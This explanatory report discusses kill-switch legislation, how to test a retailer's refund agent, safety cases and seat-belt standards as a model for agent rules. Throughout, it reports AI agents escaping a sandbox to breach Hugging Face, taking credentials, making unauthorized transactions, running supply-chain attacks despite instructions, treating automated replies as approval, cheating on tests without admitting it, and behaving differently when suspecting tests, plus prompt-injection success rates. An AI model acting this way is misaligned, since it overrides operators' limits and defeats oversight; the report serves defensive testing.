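AWS CEO Matt Garman published an essay on 23 November 2026 arguing that good engineering matters more than a kill switch. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports that he compared the switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort behind the main brakes, steering and suspension. He wanted companies to control outcomes whatever is running inside a system, to give an agent no more permissions than the person operating it has, and to stress-test those limits. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) quotes his comparison of models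 to water in a basement: "if the boundaries leave a gap, they'll go through it."

The best argument for Garman's view is that stopping an agent works only after someone has noticed a problem. At two wrongful refunds a second, the shop has lost $18,000 after a minute, while a working limit on total refunds can prevent most of that loss even if nobody notices the problem. But limits also fail, as OpenAI's did in July and September. Garman keeps the emergency brake in his comparison, and carmakers have to fit one by law. He also wrote that the engineering should continue alongside the policy debate, so he wasn't rejecting regulation outright. AWS sells the controls he recommends, and his essay appeared days before AWS's annual conference, where the company presented new ones.

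The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the bill's emergency provisions.

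The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover the shop, but it might cover the developer of the shop's model. It might also cover a cloud provider that hosts such models, which would give AWS another interest in the debate.

The sponsors argue that companies are releasing systems that take actions, with no legal duty to be able to stop them. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. In an article on Lieu's website, Moran says AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control what they build. OpenAI's failed stop in September, two months after the sponsors introduced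 the bill, supports their case more strongly than either remark. OpenAI is a leading developer and had a monitor, an alert and a reviewer in place, but it still needed two and a half hours to stop the activity.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks it would be more likely to misuse the power. He also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. His point about speed is convincing for attacks that take minutes but weaker for long ones such as the Hugging Face breach, which went on for days. It also isn't an argument against requiring companies to have a working stop of their own.

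The bill's definitions are too broad in some ways and may be too narrow in others. A "loss-of-control scenario" is any case in which a covered model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Taken literally, that includes a refund agent that pays an attacker $150 after reading an email with injected instructions, so developers might have to report thousands of trivial cases. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The sponsors could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer a test, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

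The most practical objection is disruption, which has already happened. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says Britain lost access without warning. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

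Lieu's bill would address part of that criticism. The department would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, and weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. But an order would stay in force during an appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five more days to answer, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to respond. The company could also go to court.

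Experts disagree about whether a shutdown would work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, so someone would have to find all of it first. Mondaq considers disconnection effective for most current systems, because they run in other companies' data centres. Both can be right, because a developer can stop a model that runs only on servers it controls, but once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it.

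California is studying these questions before deciding. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider kill switches as one option. About two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required them. The panel can work out what a shutdown would disrupt before the state requires kill switches, but its study doesn't oblige any developer to build a working stop in the meantime.

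In late November the federal bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended in January. ITPro lists related proposals, including a Stop Rogue AI Act that would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidelines for controlling agents. The Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act.

Whatever Congress decides, the June order shows that the shop could lose its model overnight. Handling all 10,000 tickets by hand, at five minutes each, would then take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts. A second model from another developer could take over behind the same gateway, because the $200 rule doesn't depend on which model proposes the refund. The second model would need its own behavioural baseline, so the shop should run it on a few hundred tickets a day beforehand.

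## Testing whether the controls hold

Someone at the shop has to approve the refund agent before it handles real money. That person needs a test copy of the whole system, with invented customers and a payment service that records refunds without paying them. The copy must have the same rules, permissions and network settings as the real system, or a mistake in the real settings will go unnoticed.

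### Checking the rules without the model

The tester should first replace the model with a short program that sends calls to the gateway. If she tested through the agent, the model might decline to request a $250 refund, and she wouldn't learn whether the gateway would have stopped it.

| Test | Correct result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $199.99 | Paid | The limit is too low, or the tool is broken |
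| Refund $200 | Held for approval | The rule allows "up to $200" instead of "below $200" |
| Refund $130 twice on one order | Second refund held | The limit applies to each payment, not each order |
| Refund $80 on another customer's order | Refused | The agent's token works for every customer |
| Refund to a new bank account | Refused | The payment service trusts the details in the call |
| Request a refund without using the gateway | Refused | The agent has a second route to the money |
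| Contact an unlisted address from the sandbox | Blocked | The egress rules have a gap |
| Leave an approval request unanswered | Refused | Silence or an automatic reply counts as approval |

The tests include a $199.99 refund that should be allowed, because a gateway that refused everything would pass most of the others. These rules are deterministic, so she needs to repeat a test only when something changes. Even if a solver has proved the gateway's rules, she still needs the tests that bypass the gateway.

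### Running ordinary and hostile tickets

The tester then puts the model back and gives the agent a random sample of last year's tickets, including some about gifts and lost parcels and some from the weeks after Christmas. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar test using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra do the rest, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, Astra took a password from a running service and used it without asking.

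Hostile tickets should include injected instructions, other people's order numbers and plausible lies. The tester should run each one many times, because a fraudster can try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 injections on Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult, each attempt on Astra would have only about a 0.6% chance of success, so a single round of tests could easily miss the weakness.

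An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Astra made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 6.8%. The rate was 4.3% when it had instructions on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The tester should judge each ticket by the payment service's records, not by what the agent reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has checked its own tests for cheating, where a model reaches its goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it checked attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

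### Breaking each control in turn

While tickets are still running, the tester should stop the policy engine, fill the log's storage and disconnect the token service, one at a time. Refunds should stop each time. When she turns off the content filter, tickets should go to staff.

She can also run the hostile tickets with the filter bypassed to find out how much the filter contributes. If the results don't change, either the other controls stop everything the filter catches, or the hostile tickets are too easy.

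The agent may also crash halfway through a ticket. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, Yaron Schneider, whose company Diagrid works on this problem, recommends asking whether an agent that fails at step nine of ten resumes there or starts again. His main concern is the cost of repeating the earlier steps, but the refund agent could also pay twice. The tester should stop the agent just after the gateway sends a refund, restart it, and check that the payment service recorded only one payment.

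She can test the monitoring by replaying a past incident. OpenAI did this with its new monitoring, using the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident, so the replay is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of attack.

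A drill should continue until the agent has stopped. In OpenAI's September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the run went on for more than two hours.

### Measuring lost work and testing again

The tester should run the same ordinary tickets with and without the controls. Suppose the agent completes 279 of 300 tickets without them and 267 with them. That is a loss of four percentage points, or 400 tickets a day, which would take staff about 33 hours at five minutes each. But treating the two runs as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to almost nine points. With 3,000 tickets, the margin would fall to about 1.4 points.

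Both runs need identical computers, network speeds and time limits. *"We may be flying blind"* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research at AWS which found that such settings can change an agent's benchmark score by 5 to 10 percentage points, whichever model it uses. A change that large could hide the four-point loss or make it look much worse.

The AWS researchers also found that improvements tuned to one version of a model tend to disappear when the model changes. A better model can still be worse in one respect. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but more flags for searching for credentials.

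The shop should therefore repeat all these tests after any change to the model, prompt or tools, and repeat the quick rule tests after a change to the gateway as well. It should use a fixed version of the model so that the developer can't change it unannounced. Some of the tickets should be new each time, because if the team fixes faults by studying the test tickets, a clean second run on the same tickets may show only that it fixed those particular cases.

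### How much a clean test can prove

If a proportion *p* of tickets go wrong, independently of one another, the probability that *n* tickets all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The table applies the formula to the shop's 10,000 daily tickets, with an assumed cost of $150 per bad ticket.

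| Tickets tested without a failure | 95% upper bound | Bad tickets a day at that rate | Daily loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $150 |

A test of 300 tickets with no failures is compatible with 100 bad tickets a day, though a manager may find it convincing. To show that there is at most one bad ticket a day, the shop needs about 30,000 clean tickets, or a test of about 47,000 if one ticket fails. Running the agent this often is easy, but someone also has to decide the right outcome of each ticket. At one minute each, 30,000 tickets take 500 hours.

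AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves runs when an agent fails often, but 300 tickets without a failure are too few to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, whatever the stopping rule.

The formula also assumes that the test tickets are independent and come from the same mix as real tickets. If the tester makes 30,000 tickets by changing the names in 100 emails, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tickets, for which the bound is about 3%. Fraudsters violate the second assumption because they look for the cases she didn't test.

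Two tests of Astra show how much results depend on the cases chosen. OpenAI gave it extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs. OpenAI says its own test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

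*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller in realistic office work, where it caused a third to half as many bad outcomes. This matches OpenAI's results with the confirmation instructions (8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra), though without them the difference was more than fivefold. The critic infers that OpenAI had trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI replies that it didn't build training tasks to target the forbidden-target test, but its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The uneven results fit the critic's explanation, but also fit real improvement that carries over only partly to new situations.

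Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found such suspicion in up to 50.6% of samples and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The shop should make its test tickets look real by including spelling mistakes and avoiding names such as "Test Customer 12".

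### Two controls that miss the same attacks

Suppose the shop's content filter and a second model each miss 10% of hostile tickets. The proportion that gets past both is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two controls each miss 10% of the tickets they should catch. If their errors are independent, the second control misses 10% of the tickets the first missed, so 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same tickets, 10% get past both and the second control adds nothing.

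| Overlap between the two controls | Tickets missed by the second, among those the first missed | Hostile tickets that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 10 |
| Some shared errors | 40% | 40 |
| Identical errors | 100% | 100 |

With 12 hostile tickets a day, independent controls would let one through about every eight days, while identical controls would let through more than one a day. To measure how often both controls miss the same ticket, the tester has to run both on every hostile ticket, even when the first blocks it. She needs a lot of tickets, since 300 would produce only three joint misses on average if the errors were independent.

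To reduce this overlap in its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers that monitor the model. This removes one shared cause of error, but both protections still assess the same conversation. If the shop already has a text filter, adding a limit on each order's total refunds would protect it better than adding a second text filter.

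Controls can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the attack. If one administrator's login can change the gateway, the log and the daily cap, a thief with that login can disable all three. The tester should list what the controls share, such as logins, settings files and network connections, and break each shared part as well as each control.

### AISI's tests of agents outside their scope

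AISI had a failure of its own in July 2026, when it ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times in total with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, counts 19 such instances, presumably because some runs included more than one. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. OpenAI says that AISI had left the internet connected so agents could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model to measure the model's underlying ability.

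Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. According to a comment in IT Brief UK, the most serious attempt failed only because a person rejected the agent's code, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a stronger agent.

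AISI then studied the problem using other models to simulate the internet, so the agent could not reach any real system. The agent received a difficult cybersecurity task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI measured how often the agent made a supply-chain attack, which targets software that others rely on. In the version described in OpenAI's system card, Astra acted outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

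AISI published further results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, again with the cyber classifiers off. The 29.2% is well above the 12% in the system card, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test or measure different things.

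The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate, because all three were tested on the same kind of task without the classifiers. Astra was more likely than its predecessors to go outside its scope in this test, although it did better in OpenAI's own tests. Clearer instructions reduced violations by a factor of about 30, to 2 in 500. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, so a shop would also need a technical barrier.

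The rates can't be applied to deployed systems. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and few customers give an agent a nearly impossible cybersecurity task with an open internet connection. Astra also often considered whether its environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

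Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the shop's gateway accepts approval only through an employee's login, it doesn't matter how the refund agent interprets a reply.

Test environments can have faults too. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. The network was the assigned target, so this was a test of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no security staff to respond. Since even a specialist institute can misconfigure its own test, the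 shop should have a second person check its test copy against the real system.

### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. Along with passed tests, a safety case must include the reasons those tests support the conclusion and the conditions that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. Part of the refund agent's case might look like this.

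| Claim | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't refund $200 or more without approval | Solver's proof and gateway tests | The payment service accepts refunds only through the gateway |
| A hijacked agent can refund only the customer on the ticket | Tests with other customers' orders | The payment service checks every token |
| Fewer than 10 tickets a day end in an undeserved refund | 3,000 clean tickets | Real tickets resemble the test tickets |
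| Staff can stop refunds within a minute | Timed drills | Someone is always on duty |

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed practices for training advanced models more safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the practices cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but not deployment. They combine containment, monitoring and training against misbehaviour. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

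OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of its training environment. This is a stronger test than replaying old incidents because the models can look for new weaknesses.

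The main objection is that nobody can say exactly what an agent includes or under what conditions it will operate. An aircraft has a known list of parts and is designed for a range of speeds and altitudes, but the refund agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt and tools, and on whatever strangers write in their emails. A model developer's safety case doesn't settle this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes companies that build products on a model from its definition of developers, so the shop's tools and refund rules need their own case.

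Part of the answer is to draw the boundary around what the shop controls. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing a system into smaller ones, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it, then assessing whether each could cause an unacceptable outcome alone or in combination with others. The shop can go further and assume that the model might send any request. The first two claims in the table hold under that assumption, because they depend on the gateway and the payment service, not on how the model behaves. The operating conditions then become a checkable list of tools, rules, connections and software versions. If any item changes, the approval lapses until the tester repeats the relevant tests.

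This answers the objection for large or misdirected refunds, but not for the third claim. The shop pays about 3,000 refunds a day, worth $450,000, so any daily cap must be higher. The cap can't show that most of those customers deserved their money, so the shop still depends on its sample of tickets for that. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer notes that some problems are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. He thinks the main benefit of writing a safety case is clearer thinking about such gaps.

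According to the same discussion, people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The shop can reduce this risk by having someone who didn't build the agent try to refute each claim, and by giving that person the authority to delay the launch.

The reply is weakest for a coding agent with a command line and access to thirty websites. If its owner assumes that the model might do anything those permissions allow, the worst case may be losing the company's source code, which few owners would accept. The owner then has to narrow the permissions or rely on evidence about how the model usually behaves.

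## Why a common safety standard is hard to write

The shop had to write its own rules, test attacks and pass marks before it could approve the refund agent. A car buyer doesn't have to do this for seat belts, because the manufacturer has already certified the car against a government standard. People who ask for "AI seat belts" want something similar for agents. Whether that is possible depends on what the car standard specifies and how much of it has an equivalent in software.

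### What the seat-belt standard fixes

A seat belt protects against the same hazard in every car. In a crash, the car stops suddenly and the occupant keeps moving, so the belt has to hold a body of roughly known size against a force that engineers can calculate. The American rules, which date from 1967, cover this hazard with separate tests of the belt, its attachment to the car and the injuries to the occupant.

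The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 209; Seat belt assemblies* (2011) covers the belt. In a lap and shoulder belt, the lap webbing must withstand at least 22,241 newtons, about the weight of 2.3 tonnes. The buckle must open with a force of 133 newtons or less, and stay shut when squeezed with 1,779 newtons. The belt must adjust to fit anyone from a small woman of 46.3 kg to a large man of 97.5 kg.

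The seat belt standard also limits unnecessary locking. The version for belts made before 2007 required the reel to lock before 25 mm of webbing came out at an acceleration of 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. At 0.3 g or less, a reel that reacted to the movement of the webbing was not allowed to lock within the first 51 mm.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also sets a test for the anchorages that attach the belt to the car. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) describes a test that uses two foam-covered blocks in place of an occupant's torso and pelvis. A machine pulls each block with 13,345 newtons, reaching that force within 30 seconds and holding it for 10. The anchorage passes if it sustains the force, even if the metal bends. A related crash standard sets injury limits using a dummy, and it prescribes the dummy's position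 down to where the chin touches the steering wheel.

The benefit of seat belts is also measurable. According to NHTSA's *Technical Approaches To Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020), lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks. They saved an estimated 14,955 lives in 2017.

Even so, for decades the seat belt anchorage test didn't specify where to place the test blocks. In the 1990s, NHTSA placed the pelvic block away from the seat back, and a Chrysler vehicle failed. Chrysler argued that the vehicle passed with the block against the seat back, and that the standard didn't require NHTSA's placement. A federal appeals court agreed that NHTSA had given manufacturers too little notice of that requirement, so the agency couldn't force a recall. NHTSA specified where the blocks go in 2024, and manufacturers have until September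 2027 to comply.

The Chrysler dispute concerned the position of one block on one seat. A standard stating only that an agent "must resist prompt injection" would leave open who attacks, how often, with what knowledge of the defences, and which result counts as a failure. A developer whose agent failed could dispute each of these, as Chrysler disputed the position of the block.

### The interlock that drivers unplugged

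In 1973, fewer than one in five Americans wore seat belts, so NHTSA required new cars from August of that year to have an ignition interlock, which prevented the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the agency wanted the interlock as an interim measure because automatic protection such as air bags was late.

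The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes what went wrong with the interlocks. Carmakers had about six months' warning. Sensors sometimes mistook a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and the bypass button for such cases could also fail. Many drivers disabled the system, in some cars just by pulling out a plug. A letter by Schneider (1974) in *FMVSS Interpretation* shows that by April 1974 someone was selling a device to disable it. Later that year Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or a warning buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. Since 2012 NHTSA has been able to accept an interlock as one way to meet a standard, but it still can't require interlocks.

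Approval prompts for agents have a similar problem. Most Claude Code users have bypassed them or turned them off for some commands. A standard that required a person to approve every tool call would probably fail as the interlock did, especially if most of the calls were harmless.

Later research on seat belts suggests that a short delay is a better approach. In two studies, reminders and interlocks annoyed people more when they were, or seemed, more effective. But when researchers gave 101 commercial drivers a gearshift that stayed locked for about eight seconds if they hadn't buckled up, belt use rose by 37% to 40%. The drivers could wait out the delay, so they had less reason to disable the device. The shop's 24-hour hold on refunds is a similar delay.

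People a safety standard doesn't reach can account for much of the remaining harm. In 2018, about 90% of front-seat occupants wore seat belts in the daytime, but 47% of the people who died in passenger vehicles in 2017 were unrestrained. Riskier driving by people who don't wear belts may explain some of that difference. Companies have the same problem with agents that staff build without telling the security team, since those agents are likely to have the fewest controls.

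### Which parts of the comparison fail

A seat belt can be tested against a standard force because a crash threatens every occupant in much the same way, but no single test covers every AI agent because the harm an agent can do depends on its tools. A model that can only read the returns policy can't directly lose the shop any money. With the refund tool and no daily cap, the same model could pay out almost $2 million in a day, and with a token like the one at PocketOS, it could delete the database.

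A standard can instead require that a new agent have no access to anything until someone grants it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible and a monitored gateway for the traffic. The no-access requirement has a clear pass-or-fail test, in which the tester connects an agent with no permissions and tries every tool and several outside addresses, and every attempt must fail.

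Agents also change after approval. Standard No. 209 defines a seat belt model as one combination of webbing with a specific weave and hardware with a specific design. Under a similar definition, the refund agent would become a new model whenever the shop changed the agent's prompt or added a tool, or the developer updated the language model. Each repeat of the 30,000-ticket test would take about 500 hours of checking.

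Labeling agents would be much easier. A common format could require every agent to present an identity that includes the versions of its model, prompt and tools, and require every log entry to record that identity. Investigators could then at least find out which version caused a loss.

Unlike the load that may break a seat belt's webbing, an AI agent can search for another way out. OpenAI's agents did so when they combined software flaws to reach Hugging Face. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A test therefore has to give a capable agent a fixed amount of time to search for a way to reach a forbidden target.

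Such a test would have to specify the wording of the agent's instructions as exactly as NHTSA now specifies the position of the block. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a clearer ban on internet use greatly reduced violations, so two laboratories that wrote their own instructions could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent.

A fraudster can study a shop's filter before trying to get past it, a problem that seat belt standards don't have to address. A standard is still possible, as it is for safes, which laboratories rate by how many minutes they withstand skilled attackers with specified tools. The rating measures the effort needed to break in and doesn't guarantee that the safe is impenetrable. Gray Swan's estimate of how often 15 injection attempts would defeat Astra is a similar measure. A rating like this would need an expiry date and a supply of new attacks, because an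 old set would soon measure only how well developers had prepared for it.

The last difference is that an agent's rules contain business decisions. The $200 limit depends on the shop's prices, profit margins and tolerance for fraud, and a bank or a hospital would need different rules. A standard could still require each company to declare its limit and test the controls against it. If the limit is *L*, a payment of *L* minus one cent should go through, a payment of *L* should wait for approval, and so should a second payment that brings an order's total to *L*. A laboratory could run these tests without judging whether $200 is a sensible limit.

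### Counting incidents

NHTSA can measure a 45% reduction from seat belts because the police record fatal crashes and officials know roughly how many people wear belts. No comparable data exists for AI agents. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, but OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The database may count many such cases as one incident or leave them out. Without a shared definition of an incident, these totals are of little use.

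To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for a control that reduces incidents by 45%, researchers would need to observe about 60 incidents among agents without the control, and would expect 33 among an equal number of agents with it. That is three times what the Vienna database contains. The researchers would also need to know how many agents each group had and how much work they did.

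NIST, NSA and CISA propose defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The agencies exclude actions that result from a prompt injection because they treat them as instructed by the attacker.

If the refund agent splits a $260 refund into two payments to avoid its limit, that could be a control incident. If it pays a fraudster $150 because of an injected instruction, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, read literally, would treat the second case as a loss of control too. A company could therefore have to classify the same refund differently for different federal purposes. The agencies' guidance also leaves a common severity score to future work, so each company has to decide what "significant" means.

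Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation*, wants mandatory reports with enough technical detail for other companies to build detection rules. He argues that defenders learned how to stop ransomware by studying real incidents rather than through tests before release. Such reports would help the shop more than a count would, because it could turn a report on how another retailer's agent paid a fraudster into a test ticket the next day.

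### Where the standards work stands

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative promotes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

Work on identity has progressed furthest. A NIST concept paper from the same month proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* notes that the paper excluded systems in which a language model works alone or only looks up documents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* lists questions the paper left open, including whether an agent should keep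 one identity or get a new one for each task. For the refund agent, keeping one identity would make a long history easier to follow, but a new one for each ticket would limit what someone could do with a stolen credential.

After receiving more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles on 27 October in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent must not be able to alter its log.

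These principles describe most of what the shop has already built. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a detailed practice guide, so a company that wants configuration settings to copy will have to wait.

NIST is also developing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. Outside government, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks of agents. MCP has rules for authorization. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is considering drafts such as McGuinness's on how a token should represent an agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the fields in software logs.

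| Work | What it specifies | What it leaves open | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's identity principles | Ten properties of a good identity system | Settings and tests | Nobody |
| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | Ten practices from preparation to public reporting, mainly for training and evaluation | Severity scores and pass marks | Nobody |
| NIST's overlays | Which catalogue controls suit an agent, and how to adapt them | Each organisation's own limits | No private company directly, though federal agencies must use the catalogue |
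| OWASP's list | Names and countermeasures for risks such as hijacked goals and misused tools | How much of a risk is acceptable | Nobody |
| MCP authorization | How a client obtains an OAuth token, and that a server must check the token is meant for it | Which refunds a valid token allows | Developers who choose to implement it, since authorization is optional |
| IETF drafts | Proposed token fields for the user and the agent | Much of the content, since drafts can change or expire | Nobody |
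| OpenTelemetry conventions | Common names for fields such as the agent and the tool | Protection from tampering, and whether to record prompts and arguments | Nobody |

The refund agent could follow everything in this table and still pay a fraudster $150. But common formats would save the shop work and make later regulation easier, because a law can refer to an existing log format. Contracts may also make some of these voluntary formats binding, for example if the shop's insurer or payment company requires logs in a common format.

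### What laws and accords require

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding standard for controls. High-risk systems must record events automatically, allow people to oversee and interrupt them, and resist attempts to manipulate them. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act states these duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for the detail. It sets no figure like the 13,345 newtons in the seat belt standard.

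The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary customer service. The refund agent would probably avoid most of the Act's duties, although European customers would have to be told they were dealing with AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

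President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Google was the only one of the three large cloud providers to sign. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor would examine a developer's own controls, and the audit would not cover the shop's $200 rule.

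Older law may affect the shop more. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes a 2024 Canadian ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The small-claims tribunal's ruling binds only the two parties, but other courts could easily reason the same way.

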